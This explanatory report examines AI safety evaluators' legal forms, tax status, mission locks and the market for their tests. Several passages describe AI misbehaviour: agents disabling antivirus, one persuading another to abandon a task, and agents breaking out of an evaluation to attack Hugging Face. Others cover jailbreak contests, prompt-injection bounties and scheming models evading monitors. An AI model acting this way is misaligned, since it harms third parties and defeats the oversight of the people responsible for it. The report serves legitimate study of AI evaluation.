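Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes described METR as struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. METR may now be shorter of people than of money, which would give it a weaker case for accepting developers' fees than an evaluator that can't pay its staff. Some people do move from developers to evaluators, including Tom Cunningham, an economist METR hired from OpenAI in 2025.

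## Legal form, tax status and mission lock

METR can't offer recruits shares because it is a charity, and charities have no owners. An evaluator's legal form determines how it can raise money and whether it pays tax on its fees. It also affects mission lock, the legal devices that make it hard for owners or managers to abandon an organization's stated purpose.

### Four legal forms

A new group often starts as a project of an existing charity, called its fiscal sponsor. Usually the project is not a separate legal entity. The sponsor receives the donations, employs the staff, signs the contracts and keeps a percentage of the income. The group can accept tax-deductible gifts almost at once, but the sponsor's board has the final say. Apollo Research worked under a fiscal sponsor until January 2026.

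A group that wants its own board can set up a nonprofit corporation and ask the US Internal Revenue Service to exempt it from income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. METR and SecureBio have this status. Such a nonprofit may charge for its work and make a surplus, but it must spend the surplus on its purpose.

An ordinary corporation can sell shares to a venture fund and give its staff stock options. Its shareholders elect the directors, who have wide freedom over strategy as long as they can connect it to the company's long-term value. Directors could approve biology tests that lose money, for example, if they thought the publicity was worth the cost.

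A public benefit corporation (PBC), the form Apollo chose, is an ordinary corporation in most respects, but its charter must name a specific public benefit.

| Form | Can it sell shares? | Federal tax on profits | Are gifts to it deductible? | Who has the final say? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscally sponsored project | No | Same as its sponsor | Yes, as gifts to the sponsor | The sponsor's board |
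| 501(c)(3) nonprofit | No | None, except on unrelated business | Usually | Its own board |
| Ordinary corporation | Yes | 21% | No | Directors elected by shareholders |
| Public benefit corporation | Yes | 21% | No | Directors elected by shareholders |

### When testing counts as science

The main rules for charities are in a Treasury regulation, the IRS's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019). A charity's earnings must not go to insiders, and the charity must serve public rather than private interests. An organization can fail the second requirement even if its insiders gain nothing. In one of the regulation's examples, a museum sells work by promising local artists, who have no part in running it, and gives them 90% of the price. Promoting art is a proper purpose, but the museum doesn't qualify because the artists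 benefit too much. A nonprofit evaluator whose work mainly benefited one developer could fail for the same reason.

An evaluator would naturally claim a scientific purpose, but the federal tax regulation excludes the "ordinary testing or inspection of materials or products" that companies do in the course of business. Research must also be in the public interest. It can qualify if the results are open to everyone, if it is done for the federal government or a state, or if it is otherwise meant to benefit the public, for instance through publication. The client may own any resulting patents. A nonprofit that does research only for its creators doesn't qualify unless they are charities too, so a few developers couldn't set up a charity just to test their own models.

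The closest precedent for AI testing is *Rev. Rul. 68-373* (1968), in which the IRS refused tax exemption to a nonprofit that ran clinical trials for pharmaceutical companies. The companies chose the drugs, provided all of the nonprofit's income and used the results to seek approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Although the results were freely available for publication in journals, the IRS refused the exemption because clinical testing is a normal part of a drug company's business and mainly serves the manufacturer. It added that the need for highly qualified professionals did not change the nature of the work.

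Pre-release evaluations are uncomfortably similar to the drug trials. A developer chooses the model, may pay for the test, and cites the result in a system card when it releases the product. Drug companies could not sell a drug without the trials, whereas American developers can usually decline outside testing, but this difference may not help nonprofit evaluators much. In *Rev. Rul. 78-426* (1978), the IRS held that a nonprofit certifying the safety of cargo containers under a voluntary standard served manufacturers and shippers, because uncertified containers might get held up at ports. A US law requiring outside evaluations could make it harder for charities to do them for a fee, because the tests would look even more like the drug trials.

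The IRS still uses the 1968 ruling, citing it in *Determination Letter 201701022* (2017) to turn down an organization whose main research consisted of commercially sponsored trials. *Determination Letter 202126024* (2021) rejected a health-research group that earned all its revenue from three service contracts. The group also gave software away to doctors and nurses, which the IRS did not regard as charitable in itself. These letters decide individual applications and don't set precedents, but an evaluator that depends on contracts from a few developers and releases free tools would be in a similar position.

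Other decisions favor testers. UC Davis' *Analogous Rulings Regarding Training and Testing Activities* summarizes a case in which a medical college designed and managed five studies, published the results and used them in teaching. The IRS accepted the work as part of the college's educational purpose. An evaluator can make a similar argument if it designs its own tests and tries to answer an open question, such as whether a model can conceal its abilities. The argument is much weaker if it runs a standard test on each new release because the client wants a score.

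### Testing for public safety

Congress also made "testing for public safety" a separate exempt purpose in 1954, and the phrase seems to fit AI evaluators. The change followed a 1943 case that Underwriters' Laboratories, a safety tester, lost because the court considered testing consumer products a commercial business, not a scientific purpose.

An IRS guide limits the category to consumer products, meaning those people buy for personal use. An organization that tested and labeled equipment for pleasure boats qualified, but the cargo-container tester didn't, because its customers were businesses. The drug tester failed this requirement too, because the public could not yet buy an unapproved drug.

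A chatbot that anyone can subscribe to is arguably a consumer product. An unreleased model is closer to an unapproved drug, and nobody intends to sell the "railfree" version that SecureBio tested, so the most useful dangerous-capability evaluations would probably not count as consumer product testing.

Most evaluators would not want the status anyway, because donors cannot deduct gifts to organizations that hold it and private foundations can owe a penalty tax on grants for such testing. That may not matter to a product tester funded by fees, but METR depends on donations, and several of its named supporters are foundations.

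### Tax on unrelated business

A charity can regularly run a business unrelated to its purpose, but it has to pay tax on the profit. The U.S. Code's *Taxation of Business Income of Certain Exempt Organizations* (2023) applies the corporate rate after deducting the business's costs and a further $1,000. The tax keeps charities from undercutting taxed companies that do the same work.

Income from some research is free of this tax even if the research is unrelated to the charity's purpose:

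- research for the US federal government or a state
- research by a college, university or hospital for any client
- research by an organization that mainly does fundamental research and makes its results freely available

The exclusion for governments doesn't cover foreign ones, so METR can't rely on it for its contract with the European AI Office, although METR can argue that the work furthers its own purpose and so isn't unrelated business. The exclusion for fundamental research probably doesn't apply to most evaluators either, since finding out what a particular model can do looks more like applied research. Under the exclusion for universities, a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon could do a developer's research without owing tax on the income, while a small independent charity might owe tax on the same project.

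Universities still need the work to count as research. UC Davis' *Clinical Trial/Drug Test Agreements* warns that income from testing a drug is taxable when the only purpose is to satisfy the FDA.

### A charity earns $2 million from a developer

Suppose a charity receives $7 million a year in donations, and a developer pays it another $2 million to test an unreleased model. The work costs $1.5 million in salaries and computing, so the charity makes $500,000 from it.

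The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976) supports treating the work as exempt if the charity promptly publishes substantially all the results that would be useful to others. Under the ruling, research published this way serves the public even when companies pay for it and own the patents. The charity would then owe no tax on the $500,000. But it must first show that the evaluation was research and not routine testing, since the organization in the drug ruling lost even though its results were open to publication.

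If the developer insists on secrecy for business reasons, the work counts as an unrelated business under the same 1976 ruling. The charity subtracts its costs and the $1,000, then pays 21% of the remaining $499,000, which is $104,790. An ordinary company with the same profit would pay $105,000. The tax is about 5% of the charity's fee, and the charity would owe nothing if it had charged only enough to cover its costs. SecureBio, which asks some firms to cover the cost of an assessment, would therefore owe little or no tax on that work even if the assessment stayed private.

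The greater danger is losing the exemption. The regulation lets a charity carry on an unrelated business only if this is not its main purpose, and limits activities outside its exempt purposes to an "insubstantial part" of the total, without setting a percentage. The secret contract brings in 22% of this charity's revenue, which might be acceptable for one year but would be hard to defend every year. If the charity lost its exemption, donors could no longer deduct their gifts, and its $7 million would be at risk for a $500,000 profit.

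A charity that wants to do a lot of secret work can set up a taxable company to do it. The company pays the 21% federal corporate income tax and can pass the remaining profit to the charity as dividends, which the U.S. Code excludes from the charity's taxable income. The charity's staff then have to keep the two organizations' time, costs and equipment separate.

Contracts often fall between full publication and complete secrecy. A developer may want the findings held until it releases the model. The IRS accepts a delay while a client applies for a patent, but not one that lets the client control the timing of disclosure for business reasons. Publishing within a few weeks might count as prompt, but an open-ended embargo on findings about a model that might never be released would be much riskier.

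SecureBio might leave a method out of a report because criminals could use it. The 1976 ruling addresses only secrecy for business reasons, such as protecting a client's trade secrets. The charity would have a good argument that withholding the method also serves the public, but the IRS does not appear to have ruled on an AI evaluation.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

Delaware, where many American startups incorporate, has allowed public benefit corporations (PBCs) since 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. The law doesn't fix the weight of each. An informed director with no conflict of interest meets this duty unless the decision is one that "no person of ordinary,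 sound judgment would approve".

The directors of a PBC evaluator could therefore keep running an unprofitable test for scheming, or drop it to fund a product that they argue reduces risk. They would break the law only if they ignored their duty to balance competing interests, had a personal stake in the decision or made an absurd one.

Directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to the public on account of the public benefit, so people harmed by a bad evaluation can't sue to enforce the requirement that directors balance that benefit against shareholders' interests. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue, or $2 million of shares at a listed company if that is less. At a young private company, these shareholders are mostly founders and investors, some of whom would profit if the company neglected its mission. If the organization is a charity, a state's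 attorney general can step in to protect its assets and purpose.

A PBC must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. The charter or bylaws can also require outside certification. An evaluator could adopt this requirement cheaply, and it would let customers and donors see whether the evaluator still did the tests it was set up to do.

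The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still contained a section on the votes required for certain amendments and mergers, and a company needed the holders of two-thirds of its shares to agree before it could stop being a public benefit corporation (PBC). Delaware removed this special vote in 2020. Under the ordinary rule that now applies, the board proposes the change and the holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it, though a company can set a higher threshold in its charter.

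### The first court decision on PBC directors

Until July 2026 no Delaware court had decided what these duties meant in practice. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, describes the first case. The law firm Reed Smith identifies the company as MPower Financing, a PBC that finances international students and ran short of cash in early 2025. Two lenders that already held shares in the company offered it $20 million. The deal raised their holdings from about 25% to nearly 85%, according to *Delaware Chancery* (2026). Other shareholders sued the directors who had negotiated it.

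When directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation sell control, they must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders, a rule known as Revlon after a 1986 case. In a later case, a court held that directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) don't have this duty, because they have to balance other interests with those of shareholders. It dismissed the claims, partly because the shareholders had complained about the search for a better price but had not challenged the directors' balancing as a whole. It left open whether judges should examine such sales more closely than other decisions.

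The decision gives an evaluator's directors more room to refuse a developer's generous offer if they think accepting it would end independent testing. It also shows that the form gives little protection against a new majority owner. MPower's directors approved a deal that handed control to two lenders, and the shareholders who objected could not undo it. A court might treat directors differently if they sold an evaluator without considering its public benefit at all, but no one has tested that. Weil, another law firm, notes that case law on PBCs remains scarce even though nearly two dozen of them trade on public markets or plan to.

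### Apollo's conversion

Philanthropic grants funded Apollo before investors did. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended $1,535,480 for startup costs and later $2,178,700 for general support, about $3.7 million in total. Apollo says it had publicly discussed becoming a public benefit corporation since 2023 and had been open with its funders about the possibility.

Apollo Research gave three reasons for the change in its announcement of January 20, 2026. It thought it could not meet the growing demand for its research and evaluations at scale as a nonprofit. It believed that safety research and tools lagged so far behind AI capabilities that a much larger response was needed. It also expected frontier AI safety to become a large market and wanted to shape it. The last reason explains why Apollo needed investors and not just larger grants, since foundations seldom fund the sales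 staff needed to compete in a market.

The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's seed round, joined by investors including Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo said investors offered more than it wanted to take, but it did not announce the amount raised. It also said the investors understood and supported its mission, and that the money would build a separate product arm, beginning with software that monitors AI coding agents. Philanthropy still funds part of its governance work and some of its research.

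The company also needed the intellectual property that Apollo had developed as a nonprofit. Delaware does not allow a nonprofit corporation to merge with a PBC, and charity law does not allow insiders to acquire a charity's property for less than it is worth. The IRS regulation gives the example of a charity that sells a building below market value to a company its chief executive controls. The charity keeps its exemption because its board removes the executive, tries to recover the money and adopts new rules before the IRS opens an investigation. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property, and the new company bought it from the nonprofit at that price.

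An outside valuation is the right way to set the price, but it can't capture everything the donors paid for, because much of an evaluator's value lies in its staff and in developers' trust, which the charity can't sell. Apollo has not announced the price. Its nonprofit apparently received payment rather than shares, so it may gain nothing if the company becomes very valuable. By contrast, when OpenAI created its own PBC in 2025, its nonprofit was to receive a stake worth roughly $130 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025).

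Apollo had not decided the nonprofit's future when it announced the change. It said the remaining funds would go to the nonprofit's mission, for example by helping to build the field of evaluations or supporting work on governing loss-of-control risks. Charity law also requires a 501(c)(3) to use its assets for exempt purposes, even when it closes.

To protect its mission, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board as "mission seats". Their holders must be independent of the company and its funders, and a special mandate allows them to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats at the time, so only the third was in place, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project was its first holder. A July 2026 copy of Apollo Research's website lists him as a director and three other outsiders as advisers, who would not normally have a vote.

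A single mission director on a board of three can be outvoted by the other two. Two mission directors on a board of six would need only one ally to produce a tie, which normally stops a proposal. Their influence may come less from their votes than from seeing contracts, budgets and offers that outsiders don't. Kokotajlo could also resign publicly if he thought Apollo had abandoned its purpose, which could do real damage to a company whose customers value its integrity.

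Apollo's announcement doesn't specify who can appoint and remove a mission director, which is the most important detail. By default, holders of a majority of a Delaware corporation's shares can remove a director without giving a reason. Apollo may have changed this in its charter, and it said it was still working on further governance mechanisms.

In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research said its research agenda had moved from evaluating scheming in today's models to studying whether and how future models will scheme, and that evaluations were now its second priority. It argued that tests of current models can't show what the next generation will do. Pressure from investors is an unlikely explanation, since a study of models that don't exist yet is harder to sell than an evaluation. But the change does show how much freedom a broad mission leaves, because Apollo could make evaluations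 less central without departing from its stated purpose or giving any mission director reason to object.

### Luthien's deferred guardian

Luthien, a small safety organization that builds products for AI coding agents, converted to a for-profit soon after Apollo, borrowing some of its ideas. Luthien's founders had joined Seldon Lab, a San Francisco startup program that accepts only for-profit companies. They also thought grants moved too slowly for a fast-growing market, and the IRS still had not decided whether donations to Luthien were tax-deductible.

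Luthien's founders signed agreements assigning their inventions directly to the PBC when they set it up, so it did not have to buy any intellectual property. This is simpler than Apollo's purchase, but it would have been a problem if either founder had first created something for the nonprofit, because the nonprofit would have owned it. Luthien dealt with its earlier donors one by one.

Luthien's charter allows for a director elected by a separate "Mission Guardian Entity." This resembles Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that can choose some of Anthropic's directors. Luthien has put off the appointment and set no deadline. In the meantime, both founders have signed pledges to the mission and hold shares with seven votes each.

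If the founders' shares have seven votes each and everyone else's have one, founders who own a fraction *f* of the shares have 7*f* / (7*f* + 1 − *f*) of the votes. This is more than half whenever *f* is greater than one-eighth. Founders who owned 20% of the company would have about 64% of the votes. If they started with all the shares and sold 20% of the company in each round, it would take ten rounds to bring them below one-eighth. Investors can still bargain for vetoes over particular decisions, but they could not take over the board by buying new one-vote shares.

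This voting power, which Luthien describes as protection for the mission, secures the founders' control and serves the mission only as long as they want it to. Delaying the guardian's seat makes some sense in a company of this size, since a guardian would have little to guard and a poor choice could be hard to reverse. But the best time to create the seat is before anyone has a reason to oppose it. During negotiations over a large investment, the investor may prefer that the seat stay empty.

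### Three hard cases

The devices are easiest to compare when someone has both the motive and the power to change what an evaluator does. An investor might acquire most of the votes and want to stop testing for scheming and sell only monitoring software. A frontier developer might offer $300 million for the evaluator. Or the founder herself might decide that the tests are no longer worth doing.

| Device | Hostile majority investor | Acquisition offer | Founder changes her mind |
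|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's lock on assets | Can't happen, as there are no shares | Board can sell assets at fair value, but the money stays charitable | She can leave, but the assets stay |
| PBC status alone | New board can propose dropping it | Directors may refuse, but don't have to | Little protection |
| Apollo's mission seats | Depends on who can remove the directors | One vote of three, later two of six | Directors can object and may win allies |
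| Luthien's guardian seat | No protection until someone fills it | Same | Same |
| Founders' seven-vote shares | Strong while founders own over one-eighth | Founders decide | Gives her more power to abandon the mission |
| Nonprofit control of a company | Strong if the nonprofit chooses the board | Nonprofit decides | Depends on the nonprofit's board |

The founders' votes protect Luthien from the hostile investor better than an independent director would, because the founders can choose the board, while a single director can be outvoted every time. Apollo's director might keep the seat if Apollo's charter gives the power of removal to someone other than the shareholders at large. Once appointed, Luthien's guardian would be harder to remove than an ordinary director, since Delaware law generally lets only the class of shareholders that elected a director remove that director without cause.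 PBC status offers the least protection, because the investor could replace the directors, the new directors could propose dropping the status, and the investor could vote to approve the change.

The acquisition offer is probably the most likely of the three cases. A software group acquired Haize Labs after about two years. A PBC's directors can refuse a developer's $300 million offer on the ground that the public needs an outside evaluator, and the MPower decision makes it harder for shareholders to sue them for it. But directors who own shares or options would be giving up a large payout. A mission director without such a stake could argue more freely against the sale, though the other directors can still accept the offer unless the charter requires the mission director's consent.

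A charity's board can also sell the charity's software and test questions to the developer, as long as it gets a fair price. The $300 million would have to fund charitable work, perhaps including a new evaluator. No founder or investor would get rich from the sale, so fewer people would want it.

Mission locks are weakest against a founder who changes her mind, because most of them depend on her cooperation. Shares that carry seven votes each help her make the change, and a pledge only works if someone is willing to enforce it. At a charity, she would need the board's agreement and could not take the assets. She could still resign and start a company with most of the staff, who may be worth more than the assets at an evaluator. The charity would then have money and old tests but few people to run new ones.

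She might also be right. Open Philanthropy's first grant to Apollo described work on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and on detecting deception. Its later grant put capability evaluations first, and by May 2026 Apollo cared most about future models. A charter binding Apollo to interpretability in 2023 would have locked it into an early guess about which research mattered. A broader purpose, such as reducing extreme risks from AI, avoids this but is easy to satisfy, since even selling monitoring software to a bank could arguably qualify.

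Locking a few decisions seems more sensible than locking the research agenda. A charter could require the mission directors' consent before the company sold itself to a frontier developer, dropped its PBC status or removed the consent requirement. Founders could still change their methods freely. Some investors would offer less money on these terms, and a veto could leave a company that urgently needed cash, as MPower did, with no deal. The mission directors could also change their minds, so the charter would have to specify who replaces them.

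## Which tests have paying buyers

A mission lock can stop an evaluator from dropping an unprofitable test, but someone still has to pay for the work. Investor-backed firms have mostly tested for misuse, while donors have paid for much of the work on loss of control. The simplest explanation is that developers want to buy one and not the other. It has four steps:

1. Developers buy tests that reduce a cost they would bear themselves.
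2. A broken safeguard costs them money soon, through bad publicity, lost sales to businesses and legal trouble.
3. Evidence that a model might escape human control mainly delays its release.
4. Developers therefore pay for misuse-safeguard tests and leave loss-of-control evaluations to donors.

This fits the years up to 2025 fairly well, although at least one developer offered to pay for both. It fits 2026 less well, because AI agents have begun to cause trouble for the companies that build and use them.

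### The cost of a broken safeguard

If a developer sees a 10% chance that a jailbreak will cost it $20 million in business over the next year, a $500,000 test that would halve that chance is worth buying, because it saves the developer $1 million on average. If the $20 million loss fell on strangers instead, a purely self-interested manager would not buy the test.

The services that testing firms advertise fit this reasoning because companies with products on the market need them now. Irregular tests how useful a model would be in a cyberattack and how well it withstands one, and describes its work as "not about governance or theory". According to Sequoia Capital, Irregular's customers praise its speed, the defenses it designs, and the compliance standards that help them keep critical systems online.

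The best evidence of lost sales comes from Madrona, which consults a network of more than a dozen corporate security chiefs. All of them said they needed safety and security to deploy AI agents and that the problem remained unsolved. Businesses that cannot secure agents will buy fewer of them, so developers lose revenue. But Madrona was explaining its own investment, and security chiefs are likely to consider security important. Legal exposure is harder to document. Neither Madrona nor Sequoia mentions lawsuits as a reason for buying.

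Companies do not always buy protection right away, even when a problem is already costing them money. Pau and Muppidi found in *For Startups Safeguarding AI Models, Revenue Remains Modest* that corporate IT departments had been slow to pay young startups to protect AI models, although some other cybersecurity firms were earning much more from fear of AI. Sales at HiddenLayer, one of the startups they discussed, have since grown quickly.

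Developers also pay to prevent harm that would fall mostly on other people. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a February 2025 contest in which 339 researchers attacked a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had added filters to block requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Four teams got past the filters and shared $55,000.

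Anthropic may have paid because a failure would damage its reputation, because it had promised to keep such safeguards, or because its staff feared the weapons themselves. If "cost" includes reputation and conscience, all three motives fit the claim that developers pay only to reduce their own costs. But the claim then doesn't explain why developers wouldn't also pay to find out whether a model might escape control.

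### Why safeguard tests are easy to sell

A safeguard test can have a clear pass mark. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* covers attacks in which hidden text hijacks one of its agents and makes it leak a user's data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. A researcher can check that in an afternoon by running the attack 20 times. An attack that works 70% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least ten times, while one that works 30% of the time has about a 5% chance, so the researcher and OpenAI are unlikely to disagree about the result. The rule excludes some dangerous attacks, because a criminal can keep repeating one that works only 10% of the time.

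Safeguard tests are also quick to repeat. After changing a filter, a developer can run saved attacks against the new version overnight. Anthropic's contest produced more than 300,000 chats in about a week. METR's pilot assessment of four companies covered two months and relied on judgments that a program couldn't simply rerun.

Finally, when a test finds an attack that works, the buyer can usually block it, retrain the model or buy a filter. A company that paid for a scheming evaluation could learn about a problem that nobody knows how to fix. Apollo Research reported in May 2026 that models appear better behaved when they reason about oversight, and it listed as an open question whether training against bad preferences will fail. If a developer trained a model on the scenarios in which Apollo had caught it scheming, the model might stop scheming, or it might only learn to recognize those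 scenarios.

*AI safety as a YC startup*, an essay written partly for founders in the startup program Y Combinator, argues that people pay to solve problems, but that most AI safety problems are still in the future.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

A developer expects a new model to earn $100 million a month. Shortly before release, an evaluator finds that the model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. Two months of extra work would postpone $200 million in revenue, and some customers would go to a competitor. Without the test, the model would have come out on schedule, and perhaps nothing would have gone wrong for a year.

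A developer that learns of a problem privately can still release the model or fix the problem first, so the knowledge doesn't hurt the company. But the finding does hurt the company when regulators, customers or its own staff can see it, or when it has promised to stop after a bad result. Fear of delay therefore explains why a developer might avoid an outside evaluation that could become public, but not why it would avoid studying loss of control at all.

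Misuse tests can also produce unwelcome results before a release, as SecureBio's DNA-screening test of GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI could respond that the version with safeguards refused the task. A developer with evidence of scheming can't give a similar answer unless it can show that its monitoring would catch the model. The lack of a remedy probably explains more of developers' reluctance than the delay does.

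Developers' interest also depends on how dangerous they think a model is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) suggests that a limited check of the developer's own work may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, while a model near one might also benefit from tests run by outsiders. If developers follow this advice, demand for loss-of-control evaluations should rise as models improve, even if developers' motives stay the same.

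### What developers have commissioned

Most of the outside tests that OpenAI coordinated for GPT-5 concerned loss of control rather than misuse. They covered long-horizon autonomy (how well the model works alone on long tasks), scheming, deception and the subversion of oversight, planning of laboratory work, and offensive hacking. The Forum's report likewise uses METR's tests of autonomous AI research and Apollo's tests for scheming as its examples of open-ended assessment, in which outsiders choose their own methods. It discusses attacks on safeguards separately.

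Donors covered much of the cost of dangerous-capability evaluations. METR relies almost entirely on donations. Apollo, which started in 2023 with eight researchers and engineers and a $1.4 million gap in its first-year budget, also drew on philanthropic grants. This reliance on donors doesn't prove that no developer would pay.

But OpenAI offers payment to all its outside assessors, whatever they test for, and METR declines developers' money on principle. METR's accounts therefore reflect its own rules more than what OpenAI would have paid. Apollo Research is a better test because it generally asks its clients to pay, and presumably expects some of them to agree. It has not published its fees, so it is unclear whether they covered most of the cost of an evaluation or a small part of it.

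Evaluators would have needed donors even if developers had paid in full for every test, because a fee covers only the weeks spent testing one model. Someone first had to work out how to test for scheming, at a time when no client could have ordered such a test. Gray Swan's founders also spent years studying attacks at a university before they started their company, but businesses were ready to buy the results of that research.

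### Access without payment

A developer can welcome a test without valuing it enough to buy it. In December 2024, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to use the company's next frontier models early. Such an invitation takes some staff time and carries some risk of leaks, but it brings the company free research and a reputation for openness. Payment is stronger evidence of demand, because the company could have spent the money on its own testers.

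Testers can have special access, payment, both or neither. Irregular tests models before release, and Holmes reports that its clients hired it to study how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud. METR got inside access to four companies in early 2026 and charged nothing. Bounty hunters earn money but mostly attack products that anyone can use. Any researcher can test a public model without permission or pay.

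Credits for free use of models fall somewhere between access and payment. They are weaker evidence of demand than cash, because a developer that gives an evaluator $100,000 in credits loses only the cost of the computing, which may be well below $100,000.

Few prices are public. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published make the terms of the agreement confidential, so an assessor that signed such an agreement could not normally reveal its fee without OpenAI's consent. Bounties are an exception, because a reward has to be public to attract participants. Quinn reported in the trade publication DIGIT that Anthropic had offered up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks.

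| Work | What is public about the price |
|---|---|
| Irregular's larger contracts in 2025 | At least $1 million each, according to its founders |
| Anthropic's jailbreak contest | $55,000, shared by four teams |
| Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks | Up to $25,000 |
| Gray Swan's products | No price, only growth in recurring revenue |
| Apollo's evaluations | "Fair market value", without a figure |
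| Apollo's monitoring software | Free for basic use |
| METR's risk assessments | No charge |

The known payments are for security and misuse work, which supports the argument, but only weakly, because neither Apollo nor any developer it works with has published the price of a scheming evaluation. The amounts also vary greatly. Anthropic's $55,000 comes to about 18 cents per chat in the contest, excluding HackerOne's charges and Anthropic's staff time.

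### Apollo's software for businesses

When Apollo Research became a company in January 2026, it reported "quickly growing market demand" for its safety research and evaluations. If that is accurate, loss-of-control work has buyers. But Apollo was describing demand for its own services, in an announcement that also introduced its new investors, and it gave no revenue figure or number of clients.

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues in a personal essay, *The case for AGI safety products*, that some tools would make AGI safer and also earn a profit, including software for running evaluations, monitoring agents and attacking models automatically. By AGI he means systems that could competently run safety research projects that would take a human expert six months or more. He counts Irregular and Gray Swan among the companies already building such tools.

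His argument depends on transfer, meaning that what a company learns by serving today's customers also helps with the far more capable systems it worries about. He expects those systems to be scaled-up versions of current ones. He also thinks a good method can serve several purposes, so engineers who build a reliable monitor for one kind of failure could adapt it to others. Where transfer is weak, he says, building a product only distracts from safety. He considers monitoring the most obvious candidate but acknowledges that this has yet to be verified in practice.

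He also thinks the market could be very large, since companies spend about 5% to 10% as much on IT security as on IT. He concedes that the comparison is loose, because alignment might be easy and leave fewer problems to sell solutions for. He cares about funding partly because he expects automated safety work to become expensive. He estimated that an organization could spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for it in 2026 or 2027, and guessed that venture investors would usually supply capital faster than foundations.

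Apollo's product, Watcher, monitors coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision. According to Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve*, Watcher scores each action an agent tries to take. It approves routine steps, such as reading files. It blocks dangerous ones, such as leaking a password or pushing code to a public repository, and tells the programmer why. A second component examines past sessions for failures. Security teams set rules for the whole organization, and engineers can adjust the rest.

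Apollo's May update describes the failures that its monitoring team works on, from leaked secrets and agents exceeding their instructions to scheming and subversion of oversight. A business has an obvious reason to pay for protection against leaks, and the same monitoring would give it some protection against scheming, though how much is unclear. A scheming agent might divide a harmful action into steps that each look harmless, whereas a careless agent that deletes a database makes no effort to hide it. Customers' everyday incidents would give Apollo plenty of data on carelessness but probably very little on scheming.

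Apollo Research's *AI Security Researcher*, a job advertisement, puts Watcher's use at billions of agent tokens a month across engineering teams at growing companies and large enterprises. That may not be many people, since 5 billion tokens a month would represent 100 programmers if each one's agents used 50 million. Basic use is free, so the total is better evidence that people want the software than that they will pay for it.

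On the sales page for Watcher, Apollo Research lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as part of its track record. This also suggests why Apollo might keep evaluating models even for low fees. Like Gray Swan, it can use the laboratories' trust to win over businesses, so a scheming evaluation that loses money could still pay for itself as advertising.

Hobbhahn expects commercial pressure and describes how it could pull a company "sideways". If developers prove too small a market, a firm that began by serving them would drift toward business products with no clear connection to extreme risk. Customers might also pay more to learn how capable their agents are than how safe they are. He admits that he worries about his own reasoning, because one can nearly always argue that a profitable compromise will help safety in the long run.

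### Loss of control sold as security

Other companies sell parts of the same work as security. In Sequoia Capital's *Securing the AI Frontier*, an interview from late 2025, Irregular's Dan Lahav described a simulated company in which an AI agent looked after files. An attacker's message told the agent to download something, but the antivirus program Windows Defender blocked the download. The agent searched the files it could read, found a password in one, and used it to gain wider access until it could shut Defender down. Lahav stressed that this happened in a toy setup.

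That agent was carrying out an attacker's instructions, so the case counts as misuse. In another of his examples, there was no attacker. One agent decided that it had worked long enough on a critical security task and persuaded a second agent to stop as well. This was a small loss of control, not a catastrophe, but a business that relied on the agents would want to know about it.

Lahav suggests that businesses start by treating agents as a new form of insider risk, the danger posed by a company's own staff. He said Irregular began with the laboratories because they meet each new problem first, so working with them shows Irregular what other businesses will need six to 24 months later. By this logic, tests for loss of control lacked buyers partly because few businesses had agents that could do much damage.

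Leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Mistral have invested in White Circle, which sells software for controlling AI at work, according to Nolan.

### Demand after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cyber evaluation and, without being told to by any outsider, attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

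This weakens the claim that evidence about control mainly causes delay. A developer that misses such a problem now risks harming another company and having to explain itself publicly, much as it would after a serious jailbreak. Paying someone to find the problem first makes more commercial sense than it did a year earlier.

Some of the interest came before the attack. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* dates the lessons from Apollo's first test of a developer's monitoring system to July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. In that test, Apollo attacked auto mode, the system that decides whether Anthropic's coding agent may take its next action. Apollo ran a similar pilot on OpenAI's Codex auto-review in September and is working with OpenAI to fix the weaknesses.

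These pilots share the features that make safeguard tests easy to sell. A harmful action either gets past the monitor or it doesn't, testers can try again after each change, and the developer knows what to repair. The pilots are good evidence that two developers will give access to such work, but weak evidence that they will pay for it, because Apollo Research's summary doesn't mention a fee. In September, Apollo argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development. It now plans to concentrate on embedded evaluations, in which its staff would work inside a developer.

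Governments may become steadier customers, because they have reasons to pay that don't depend on a developer's costs. The UK government is a customer of Irregular, according to Sequoia, and the European AI Office pays METR for help with loss-of-control risks. In May, before the attack, Apollo announced a Washington office in response to "significantly increased US government interest", though that interest may not lead to contracts. Hobbhahn thinks most governance work belongs in nonprofits or in small teams without profit targets.

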